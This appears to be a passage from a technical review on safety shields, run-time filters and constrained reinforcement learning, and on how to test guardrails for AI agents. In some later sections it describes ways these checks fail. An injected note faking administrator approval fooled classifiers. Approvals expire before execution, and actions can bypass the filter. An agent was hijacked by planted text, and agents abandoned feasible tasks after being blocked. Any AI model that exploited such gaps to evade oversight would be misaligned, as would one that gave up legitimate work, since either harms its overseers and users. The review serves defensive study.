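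The method was tested on a simulated robot that measures its distance to obstacles in a limited number of directions. One set of rules prevents collisions, and another prevents loops by forbidding the robot to repeat a recent action in the same place. Together, these rules can forbid every action. When the loop rule covered the last 100 steps, the shield always found a permitted action in 500 test episodes. The formal check nevertheless showed that the rules were not realizable, meaning that the shield could not be guaranteed to always have a permitted action, so testing can't replace the proof. With the same 100-step memory but a coarser grid of actions, the shield had no permitted action at some point in 336 of 500 episodes.

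The proof does not establish that the rules are adequate. Kim and colleagues give a simplified example of an agent at position x on a line that must never go below zero. Their rule forbids steps below −1 whenever x is less than 1. The rule is realizable, because the agent can always comply by standing still. But at x = 0.5 it permits a step of −0.8, which takes the agent to −0.3. The correct condition is x + a ≥ 0, where a is the step.

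### Choosing among several safe actions

When a safe action is certain to exist, the shield has to pick one. Kim and colleagues' shield can choose the safe turn closest to the one the policy proposed. They tested this on a policy that had no access to its distance sensor and crashed in 78% of runs without the shield. The collision rules alone prevented the crashes, but the robot reached its goal in only 40% of runs because it often moved back and forth until time ran out. The loop rule raised success to 47%, and choosing the closest safe turn raised it to 69%. About 1% of runs with the loop rule still ended in a collision because the shield's sensor readings had gaps.

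Staying close to the policy's command helped in the navigation task but left more hazard in the battery study. This is probably because passing close to an obstacle does no harm in navigation, while in the battery study being close to the terminals is itself the hazard.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, choose by simulating the consequences. Their agent moves through a small grid and has a learned table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in cell s. If its plan is unsafe within the next N steps, the shield does the following:

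1. It copies the values for all cells that the agent can reach within N + 1 steps.
2. It simulates moves from nearby cells, replaces every unsafe move with a safe fallback, and updates the copied values.
3. It normally takes the action with the highest updated value, after a final safety check, and occasionally picks one at random to escape from loops.

Each update follows the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

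where r is the reward, s′ is the next cell, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, α = 0.1 is the learning rate and γ = 0.99 is the discount factor. Suppose the best action in a cell has a value of 40 but now leads into a new wall. The shield replaces it with "stop", which earns −1 for the lost time and leaves the agent in the same cell. The value falls to 40 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.99 × 40 − 40) = 39.86. After enough simulated attempts, a detour worth 39 becomes the better choice.

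In a test with new obstacles across the learned route, a shield that always replaced unsafe moves with "stop" kept the agent safe but left it stuck forever. With the predictive shield, the agent also got stuck at N = 0. At N = 1 it found a way round, and its paths were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible. Increasing N to 2 reduced the excess to 5% but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

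The fixed "stop" did better in another test, where a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third step. Waiting was optimal there, and the predictive shield's paths were 5% to 6% longer than necessary. A detour would have been faster if the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later. Moving obstacles are harder to plan for. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their grid.

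### Selecting a fallback

The choice depends on the cause of the rejection and on whether waiting is safe:

| Result of the tests | If waiting is safe | If waiting is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A compliant action exists outside the list | Take it, or give a language model the list of permitted actions and ask again | Take it at once |
| The prefix has broken a rule | Refer the case to a person | Apply a compensation rule if there is one, and keep enforcing the other rules |
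| No rule is broken, but no action complies | Let a person decide which rule should give way | Use a backup controller whose recovery the filter has already verified, or else the least serious violation |
| One suspect rule blocks all the candidates | Keep the block and ask the rule's owner | Treat the rule as valid for now and review it afterwards |

The raw prediction is not in the table because it must pass the next-action check, and it then counts as a compliant action.

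Suppose a helpdesk clerk rated a ticket critical at 9:00, and somebody must take charge of it by 13:00. It is now 12:00. Resolving the ticket takes two hours, and taking charge takes a minute. The network predicts (R, C), and the five nearest suffixes in the log also omit T, so all of them fail.

Replaying the prefix ⟨S⟩ shows that it breaks no rule. The filter then tests every activity. C fails because nobody has resolved the ticket, and R fails because the clerk would not finish until 14:00, after the deadline for taking charge. T and another S both pass, so the candidate list was too narrow, and the system can choose between two compliant actions.

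T is the better choice because the case can then finish with R and C, while T would still be required after another S. Waiting for a supervisor would be safe only until shortly before 13:00. The purchase-order technique would recommend R, the network's most likely next activity, and the clerk would miss the deadline. Once the clerk has taken charge, the prefix is ⟨S, T⟩, and the network's original suffix (R, C) passes the check.

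## Comparison with constrained optimisation in safe reinforcement learning

A filter needs a fallback only because the predictor proposes forbidden actions. Constrained optimisation is meant to train the predictor not to propose them. Mezini and colleagues did something similar by adding a fixed-weight penalty for rule-breaking to the training of a process predictor. Researchers in reinforcement learning more often set a limit on rule-breaking and let the training procedure find the weight.

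### A limit on the average cost

The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost function, which charges for undesirable steps, and a limit d to an ordinary Markov decision process. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it, the task is to find the policy π that

maximises J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d,

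where rₜ is the reward and cₜ the cost at step t. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

The *Lagrangian* combines the reward and the constraint in one objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets the weight of the cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violation. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

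λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)),

where α is a learning rate. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the purchase order example, skipping the mandatory activity D saves two hours. Suppose the reward is the hours saved, each order that skips D has a cost of 1, the cost limit is 0.05 and there is no discounting. If the policy skips D with probability p, the Lagrangian is L = 2p − λ(p − 0.05). The best policy always skips D if λ is below 2 and never skips it if λ is above 2. With a step size of α = 0.5 and λ starting at zero, the policy skips D in every order, and λ grows by 0.475 per update until it reaches 2.375 after five updates. The policy then stops skipping D, and λ falls by 0.025 per update until it drops below 2 and the skipping resumes. In the long run, the policy skips D in every order for one update in twenty. The cost averages 0.05 over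 training, although hardly any individual policy has that cost.

Real policies change more gradually, so they swing less, but the problem is well known. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the multiplier's delayed response makes policies alternate between violating constraints and being overly cautious. *PID Lagrangian* methods use a remedy from control engineering. The basic update reacts only to the accumulated error, so these methods add terms for the current error and its rate of change, which damp the swings.

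A fixed λ avoids the oscillation but is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues tried several values on a simulated four-legged robot that earned rewards for running in a wide circle and incurred costs outside a smaller safe area. With λ = 1, the robot accumulated very high costs, while with λ = 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues' own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates the multiplier afresh at every update. It uses runs of the current policy π_k to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet two conditions:

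- The estimated cost is at most d.
- The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_k, a measure of how much the action probabilities change, is at most δ.

The second condition is necessary because runs of the old policy provide little information about a very different one. If no policy within this distance meets the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

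J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from taking one action from the new policy and then following the old one. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 1,400 times ε. It also leaves out errors from the approximations and sampled estimates used in the practical algorithm.

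In tests on simulated robots, CPO did better than the bound suggests, bringing the cost almost directly to the limit and keeping it there. A Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training, but not consistently before then.

Later algorithms change how each update treats the constraint. According to *CSPO* (2026), C-TRPO builds the constraint into its measure of distance between policies, which makes updates near the limit more conservative. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first improves the reward and then moves the policy to the nearest one that satisfies the constraint.

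### What an average limit permits

In the purchase-order example, the best policy within the limit skips D in exactly 5% of orders, because every skip saves two hours. Out of 1,000 orders, about 50 would miss a mandatory step and the constraint would still hold. A filter that checks every step would reject all of these skips.

An average also does not show how violations are distributed across runs. A policy with a cost of 1 in every run has the same average cost as one with a cost of 20 in 5% of runs and 0 in the rest. Discounting gives later violations less weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 has 37% of the weight of one at the start.

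In theory, setting the limit to zero would forbid every violation, since non-negative values average zero only if they are all zero. But training estimates the average from a sample. If a policy breaks the rule in 1% of runs, a batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no violation.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the *probability* that a run's total cost C exceeds a threshold ℓ. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds this probability using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost:

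P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), for μ < ℓ.

If the mean is 50, the standard deviation 5 and the threshold 100, at most about 1% of runs can reach the threshold, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The target in three simulated tasks (running on a limited battery, steering around hazards and crossing an icy lake) was for at most 2% of runs to exceed the threshold. CPO, adapted to count these runs, settled at 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% respectively. Canary settled at 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, but it earned less reward than CPO in every task (81 instead of 203 in the battery task). A method that meets its target still permits some runs above the threshold.

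A limit on expected cost over the whole run can exclude policies that a risk threshold at each step permits. Cano Córdoba's shield allowed an agent to keep choosing one more risky hour until it was certain to wreck its machine. A sufficiently low expected-cost limit would exclude that policy, because it applies to the total risk over all those hours. Constrained training also needs no model of the environment, because the agent learns the costs from experience. It therefore suits quantities where the average matters, such as energy use, and settings where violations during training do little damage.

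### Replacing, projecting and masking

Filters impose the rule on each action, but they differ in what they do with an unsafe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 47 works that guarantee safety both during training and afterwards, and sorted them into three groups:

- **Replacement** substitutes a safe action, chosen at random or by a failsafe controller. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield with a ranked list belongs here.
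- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one.
- **Masking** restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses.

Suppose a robot can drive towards a wall at 0 to 4 metres per second, but only speeds up to 2 are currently safe, and the policy outputs 3. Replacing this action with one from a failsafe controller might stop the robot. Projection reduces the speed to 2. A mask for continuous actions can rescale the whole range, turning 3 into 1.5. It also turns a safe command of 1 into 0.5, so it is a poor fit for a policy trained without it.

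Projection needs a precise condition for a safe action, and a *control barrier function* can provide one. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In a simple version, an action is permitted if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge, but only at a speed that shrinks with the remaining distance. For the robot, let h be its distance from the wall in metres and let α be 0.5 per second. At 4 metres it may drive at up to 2 metres per second, and at 1 metre only at 0.5, so it never reaches the wall.

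The filter then searches for the permitted action closest to the proposed one, as barrier projection does in the battery study. If the system's motion depends linearly on the action, this search is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

Finding h is difficult. Distance alone works for a robot that can change its speed instantly, but a car needs a function that also accounts for its speed and braking power. Krasowski and colleagues add that moving obstacles make h even harder to find. The main alternative, *model predictive control*, looks for the closest action that starts a safe sequence ending in a backup controller's invariant set. If the solver finds no such sequence, the system can continue with the one it found at the previous step.

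Projection also complicates learning. Commands of 3 and 4 metres per second both become 2, so they earn the same reward, which doesn't show which command was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Another approach makes the projection part of the policy, so that training accounts for it. With suitable modifications, this approach matched or beat the penalty method for deterministic policies, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

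### Which correction works best

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three corrections on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The unprotected agents still broke the safety limits after training had converged, while the protected agents never did.

Replacement earned the most reward on average in the quadrotor task and intervened least. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the solver without a solution, so it needed a failsafe controller. Projection also tended to leave the quadrotor at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remained at the next step. Adding a penalty for each intervention gave replacement and projection their best rewards and lowest intervention rates.

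The masking method in this benchmark could represent the safe actions only as a box centred on the full range, which excluded many of them. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced masks for more general convex sets and compared them with random replacement. In a navigation task, the average return was 18.6 with the best mask and −60.2 with replacement. For a simulated two-legged walker with a limit on its total power, the figures were 1,942 and 235. Masking and replacement gave nearly equal results for two quadrotors.

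Replacement's lead in the earlier benchmark therefore does not hold in general. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking does better when the safe set is not too small a fraction of all actions. Their walker does not fit this pattern, since only about 8% of its actions were permitted, although the permitted set was the same in every state. The masks also need a convex set whose centre and boundary the software can compute. Replacement and projection need only one safe action, which Jin and colleagues give as one reason they often take less computation.

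### Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding

A safe replacement action can still hinder the task. *Model predictive shielding* (MPS) works much like Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, with a backup policy that takes over whenever a simulation fails to show that the system could recover from the learned policy's next action. A robot heading for an obstacle then brakes and stops, even if it could have driven around it.

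Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this reaction with a planner. Their method, DMPS, searches for the sequence of n actions that maximises

Σ γⁱr(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1 and the backup policy must be able to recover from every state on the way. The Q term is the learned policy's own estimate of later rewards, so the planner can take account of events beyond its horizon. The robot carries out the first action of the plan. If the planner finds nothing, the ordinary backup policy takes over. During training, the learned policy receives a penalty for each rejected proposal and also learns from the planner's actions.

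The tests covered 13 simulated tasks. Five had a static environment, such as a road or fixed obstacles. The other eight had moving obstacles, including rotating circular walls with a gap through which the robot had to reach its goal. Besides MPS, Banerjee and colleagues tested CPO, PPO-Lagrangian (a standard learning algorithm with a learned multiplier) and TD3 (another standard algorithm, here with a penalty for unsafe steps). They also tested an earlier shielding method, REVEL, but only on the static tasks because it needs a detailed model of the environment. Averaging their results over the eight moving tasks gives:

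| Method | Shield interventions per run | Violations per run | Return at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPS | 21.3 | None, by construction | 11.9 |
| MPS | 90.4 | None, by construction | 7.3 |
| CPO | No shield | 4.0 | −9.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No shield | 7.0 | −5.2 |
| TD3 with penalty | No shield | 0.7 | −3.8 |

DMPS needed 76% fewer interventions than MPS, the next best method. The reduction ranged from 27% to 94% across the moving-obstacle tasks, excluding one where both methods rarely intervened. The paper also reports 29% higher returns, but simple averages of its results give 41% over all 13 tasks and 65% over the moving-obstacle tasks. These averages mix tasks with different reward scales, so comparing returns task by task is more reliable. DMPS had higher returns than MPS in seven of the eight moving-obstacle tasks and equal returns in the other.

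The constrained methods did badly in the tasks with moving obstacles because they learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles. They did better in the static tasks. In one, CPO earned a reward of 33.0 with 0.9 violations per run, while DMPS earned 20.2 with none.

The comparison between shields and constrained training is uneven. Safety is measured by interventions for the shields and by violations for the constrained methods, so the two measures cannot be compared. The shields also had a perfect, deterministic model of the environment, which the constrained methods did not use, and CPO's constraint allowed a fixed number of violations. The results show how much such a model helps, but not how DMPS would perform with an inaccurate one.

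Planning took 0.4 seconds per step with a horizon of five actions. The code was unoptimised, but the search grows exponentially with the horizon, and a horizon of one action did not work.

The planner can protect a policy that someone else has already trained if an estimate of future rewards is available. But a fixed policy would not learn from the planner, so the planner's interventions would not become rarer over time as they did in these tests.

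### Five designs compared

| Design | Model needed | When the rule binds | Guarantee and assumptions | Run-time cost | If no candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k filter with unchecked fallback | The rules | Whenever a candidate passes | Passing candidates comply if the rules are correct; the fallback has no guarantee | Up to k checks | The predictor's own output goes out |
| Filter with safe fallback | The rules, plus a model of what can happen during the fallback | At every decision | Actions stay safe if the model is correct and recovery is verified in advance | The checks, plus a simulation or search for some fallbacks | The system waits, recovers or asks a person |
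| Precomputed shield | The rules and a conservative model of the environment | At every decision | No violation if the system starts in the winning region and the model covers everything that happens | Usually a table lookup, after a possibly long computation beforehand | The shield takes a safe action from outside the list |
| Constrained training | None, but a measurable cost and a place to train | During training, on average | Expected cost close to the limit if training succeeds and conditions stay the same | None beyond the policy itself | No check takes place, so the policy's action goes ahead |
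| Constrained training plus filter | The filter's model and a measurable cost | On average in training, then at every decision | The filter's guarantee, with the same assumptions | The filter's cost, usually with fewer fallbacks | The filter's fallback applies |

If the builder can retrain the recommender, the best design is usually to combine constrained training with a run-time filter. Training reduces the number of bad proposals, and the filter rejects the rest. The training constraints should cover the same rules as the filter, or the recommender may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects.

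If the predictor is already trained and can't be changed, neither design that involves training can be used. The best general choice is then a filter with a safe fallback, though a precomputed shield is better if outside events can force a violation and the builder has a conservative model small enough to analyse.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield on five fixed navigation policies, the best of more than 250 they had trained. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet formal verification found inputs that led each of them to behave unsafely. In another test, the policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without the shield and zero with it. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of their actions, but running it at every step had an overhead of 31 to 40 times. Corsi and colleagues therefore used verification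 to find in advance the regions of the input space where the policy is always safe, and ran the shield only in the others. This works because the policy is fixed, and retraining it would require a new verification.

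## Testing the filter and finding its faults

Like Corsi and colleagues' navigation policies, a filter can look sound in a short test and still be unsafe. Its proof covers only the check, but many faults are in the rules, in the incoming data, or in a route that lets actions bypass the check. Tests therefore have to cover everything the system issues, including the fallback's output.

### What to measure

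| Measure | How to count it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Issued actions that break a rule, as a share of all issued actions | Counting only the actions that the filter checked |
| Intervention rate | Decisions at which the filter changes or blocks the predictor's first choice | Taking a high rate as a sign of safety |
| Fallback rate | Decisions at which every candidate fails | Averaging over decisions that never reached the filter |
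| False-block rate | Compliant candidates that the filter rejects, as a share of all compliant candidates | Ignoring how these blocks add up over a long run |
| Task success | Cases that reach their goal without a violation | Leaving out the cases that the filter stopped |
| Delay | Time from the first proposal to the issued action | Timing a single check and ignoring retries |

A test needs a way to identify violations that is independent of the filter's own model. If the tester reuses that model, every approved action complies by definition, even if the model lacks an important rule.

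Identifying false blocks also requires an independent judgment, because the task's later success or failure is a poor guide to whether a block was correct. *CANDID* (2026), which describes a control method for agents that operate computers, counts a changed action as a false positive if the task then fails. The paper urges caution with this count. One of its controls acts mainly on runs that are already stuck, and such runs may fail even after a sensible correction.

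A filter's rates per action and per run can differ widely. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of each other, it interrupts 33% of harmless runs that last 100 actions. *MobileGrail* (2026), on a guardrail for agents that operate phones, reports the share of harmless runs with at least one block. Counting by run can also make a filter look better than it is. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts an unsafe run as caught if the guardrail intervenes at any time before the run ends, which may be after the harm. *MobileGrail* instead counts blocks at the harmful step and lists premature blocks separately.

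A filter that blocks every action allows no violations, so the violation rate means little without the task success rate. *MobileGrail* divides the number of successful attacks by the number of runs that did not fail for harmless reasons, so a guardrail can't improve its score just by making the agent fail. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers classified 300 runs of a coding agent with guardrails. The user lost legitimate work in 55 of them, mainly because the agent gave up on feasible tasks after being blocked.

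### An accounting example

Suppose a recommender has the same exits as Weinzierl and colleagues' technique and issues 1,000 recommendations. All the numbers are invented.

| Route | Recommendations | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted total is within the threshold, so no check takes place | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| At least one candidate passes the check | 360 | 0 |
| Every candidate fails, and the raw prediction goes out | 40 | 20 (50%) |
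| All routes | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |

The checker made no errors in 400 decisions, yet 50 violations remain. Testing only the approved candidates would give a violation rate of zero.

Retrieving more candidates or using a safe fallback can remove at most the 20 violations that came from the fallback. The other 30 will remain until the filter also checks recommendations within the threshold. The fallback rate is 4% of all recommendations but 10% of those that reached the filter, so a report should state which denominator it uses.

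These figures don't show how many violations the filter prevented. To count those, the system has to record the predictor's first choice at every decision, including the choices that the filter replaced.

### What a test without violations establishes

If each run has a probability p of a violation, the probability of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean runs, a violation rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible at 95% confidence (the *rule of three*). With 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives 299 as the exact number of clean runs needed to rule out a 1% rate at that confidence.

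Corsi and colleagues' 100 trials without a collision were therefore compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%. In their other test, the collision rates without the shield were all below 1%, and 100 trials at such rates would usually include no collisions.

The rule applies to each route separately. In the accounting example, only one recommendation in 25 comes from the fallback, so collecting 300 fallback recommendations takes about 7,500 recommendations in total. Constructing cases that force a total rejection is quicker, but those cases can't be used to estimate how often total rejections happen.

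Runs are often less independent than they look. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran the scoring of programs written by coding agents under a restrictive policy, and no program lost its verdict. Among the programs that could have shown an effect, the upper limit on the rate of lost verdicts is 4.95% if the programs are independent. But those programs came from only 25 tasks, and if only the tasks are independent, the upper limit on the share of affected tasks is 11.29%. Similarly, 20 recommendations for one purchase order in a process log may amount to a single test.

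A reported zero supports no bound without a sample size. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers and found that even the counts were not comparable, because one result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each.

### A wrong or outdated model

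A shield can work perfectly until one assumption about the environment fails. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mine where a pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present. The model was built on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. One version of the shield used an unchecked fallback when no action satisfied both rules.

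With this shield, every training episode complied. In the evaluation, high water and methane did occur together, and no episode complied. The shield still replaced the policy's action at 40% of steps, so the intervention rate did not reveal the failure.

A separate monitor can catch this fault when it happens, because the model rules out an event that has just occurred. Georgescu and colleagues' system watches for such events, pauses the agent and computes weaker rules that can still be satisfied. In the mine, the repaired rules require pumping only when there is no methane. Every evaluation episode then complied, and the shield overrode the agent at 19% of steps. But compliance was measured against the repaired rules, so leaving the water high during a methane leak did not count as a violation. Somebody should approve in advance which rule to weaken.

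In an office, the usual symptom is a fall in the share of real events that the model accepts. *AVOCADO* (2025), a challenge for software that analyses business events as they arrive, includes tests in which the process changes suddenly, gradually or repeatedly and measured conformance should drop. Missing events, or staff who have started breaking the rules, can cause the same drop, so a person has to look at the rejected events before changing the model.

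A new rule can be tested on old runs before release, as Yu and colleagues did with their compiled policies. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, turned the replay into an acceptance test for rules that a language model writes from an agent's past failures. A rule passes if it meets three conditions:

- It blocks at least one action in at least 30% of the failed runs.
- It blocks at most 15% of the actions that had an effect, counted over the successful runs and the better failed ones.
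- It blocks at most 10% of the actions in successful runs.

On held-out runs, the rate of harmful blocking was 6.5% for accepted rules and 23.1% for rejected ones. Successful runs are essential evidence, because a rule that the model wrote from failures alone blocked actions in 61.4% of them.

### A misread state

Even with a correct model, the filter gives wrong verdicts if it has the wrong current state. In the helpdesk process, suppose the log is missing the event in which somebody takes charge of a ticket. The filter then stops staff from closing the ticket, which is a false block. If the log is instead missing the event that assigned a seriousness level, the filter has no record that somebody must take charge of the ticket, so it lets staff close the ticket even if nobody has.

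The first error soon produces complaints, but the second produces none. A tester can look for both by rebuilding the state from the original records and comparing it with the filter's stored state. The tester should also deliberately delete, duplicate, delay and reorder events. Repeating a decision does not reveal these errors, because the same wrong input gives the same wrong verdict. Bolla's robot simulations showed that errors of a few millimetres in estimated positions can remove most of a filter's benefit.

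### A verdict that has expired

Suppose a filter approves a price change on a purchase order at 10:00, the goods arrive at 10:05, and the clerk changes the price at 10:10. The approval was correct at 10:00, but the change breaks a rule because the goods have since arrived.

Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, call this the evaluation–execution gap. In their example, a software agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their controller handles this in three steps:

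1. It stores every fact and rule version on which the approval depends.
2. If any of them changes, it cancels the permission, even if the old value later returns.
3. Immediately before execution, it checks that the permission is still valid, and no relevant event may enter the record between this check and the action.

Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 hand-written cases, which included 23 actions that should not have gone ahead. Fifteen of them took effect when the system relied on the original verdict, compared with one under the new controller. That action was valid when the controller released it, but the facts changed before the outside system had finished. The controller made more work for people, referring 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 before. It also needlessly held up one of the 15 faultless cases.

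This shows that the mechanism works as specified, but gives little evidence of how much it would help in practice. The authors wrote the rules and the cases, and deliberately chose a comparison system that never checks twice. Two of the four authors also have email addresses at a company in this field. The authors concede that a simpler system that checks the current facts at execution could catch many of the same changes.

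For a filter with a behavioural model, that simpler system is often enough, because checking the next action again takes one table lookup. When there are many facts, the builder has to decide which changes should cancel an approval. In five test cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, cancelling on any change caused 74 new decisions and five needless cancellations, while tracking only the relevant facts caused none. But if the builder overlooks a relevant fact, an expired approval stays in force.

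A human approval can also be out of date by the time the action runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes how LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, shows a reviewer the situation at the time of the request, accepts the approval later and then executes the action without checking again. In one experiment without extra protection, all 14 proposed changes went through, including eight that lacked valid authority.

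Rechecking shortens the gap between the verdict and the action, but closes it only if the last check and the action happen as a single step. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a set of defences, including a monitor for changed data, that cut the share of runs with flaws caused by this gap only from 12% to 8%. A direct test is to change a relevant fact after the verdict and see whether the action still goes ahead.

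### Decisions that bypass the filter

An action that never reaches the filter leaves no entry in its log, so the tester has to start with the payment system or database and look for a valid verdict for every change. Bhadane and colleagues exclude direct database edits and alternative payment routes from their guarantee. Their design reduces the problem by giving the necessary credentials only to a component that must query the controller first.

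Some bypasses are deliberate. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, because reads change nothing and users can review and undo the edits. Exemptions that users write are riskier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had exempted some shell commands from approval, often so broadly that almost any program could run. The automatic mode ignores the broadest of these.

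Exempting some types of action from a filter also affects its measured false-block rate. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security design for agents, reports no false blocks among 50 legitimate actions when error-prone types of action skipped its classifier and went to a second evaluator. With the classifier active for every type, the system blocked 18 of the 50. A false-block rate therefore applies only to the configuration tested. By the rule of three, zero false blocks in 50 actions is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

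A time-out can accidentally let actions bypass the filter. To test for this, the tester should switch the filter off during a run and check that the system waits or hands over to its backup controller.

### When the checker is a fallible classifier

Rules such as "the email contains no personal data" have no exact test, so the checker estimates a risk score for each proposal and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces *misses* (violations that get through) but increases false blocks.

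Here is an invented example with three levels of evidence:

| Evidence | Share of violations | Share of compliant actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 60% | 2% |
| Odd | 30% | 18% |
| Clean | 10% | 80% |

A filter that blocks only alarming proposals misses 40% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of compliant actions. If it also blocks odd proposals, it misses 10% of violations but wrongly blocks 20% of compliant actions. Guaranteeing that it never misses a violation would require blocking every proposal.

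Ray's Theorem 2 gives the best possible trade-off when blocking does not change what the agent proposes. The checker should block actions by evidence level, starting with the highest ratio of the second column to the third: 30 for "alarming", then 1.7 for "odd" and 0.125 for "clean". It can block at random within one level to reach rates in between. No other rule or combination of checkers does better with the same information. A builder who needs fewer errors of both kinds has to give the checker more information, such as whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page.

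Choosing the threshold requires known violations. Ray uses a standard method that ranks n of them by score and sets the threshold at position (n + 1)τ from the bottom, rounded down, where τ is the permitted miss rate. If the position is zero, the method blocks everything. A 5% miss rate therefore requires at least 19 known violations. Holding the risk over a 20-step run to 5%, split equally between the steps, means τ = 0.25% and requires at least 399. Ray's test set had only 35 violations, and half of them, fewer than the required 19, were used to set the threshold. At τ = 5%, all 23 language models in the test therefore blocked everything.

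Text can also mislead a checker that reads it. When Ray added a short note suggesting that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models. This trick does not work on a behavioural model as long as its events come from trusted records.

Anthropic's classifier shows the trade-off in a working product. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders those blocks:

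| Stages | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The miss rates come from just 52 real cases, so the true rate behind the 17% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

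Whether such a checker is acceptable depends on the alternative. In a later experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the decline suggests that a fallback may work poorly if it refers many decisions to people.

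Improving a checker on known failures can produce a misleadingly good score. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the rate in ordinary use.

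### When blocking changes the next proposal

Theorem 2 assumes that a block does not affect later proposals. But an agent that learns of a block may try a safer route, give up or attempt something worse.

Ray proves that tests without blocking cannot always predict what happens once blocking is turned on. Two agents can behave identically when nothing blocks them, and a checker can be equally accurate on both, yet after a first block one agent stops safely while the other proposes a new violation. The second agent needs more intervention to stay safe, but no analysis of unblocked runs could tell the two apart. Replaying a rule over old logs has the same limitation, because it shows what the rule would have blocked but not what would have happened next.

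Ray also ran a small language-model agent through 949 simulated tasks in which planted text tried to hijack it:

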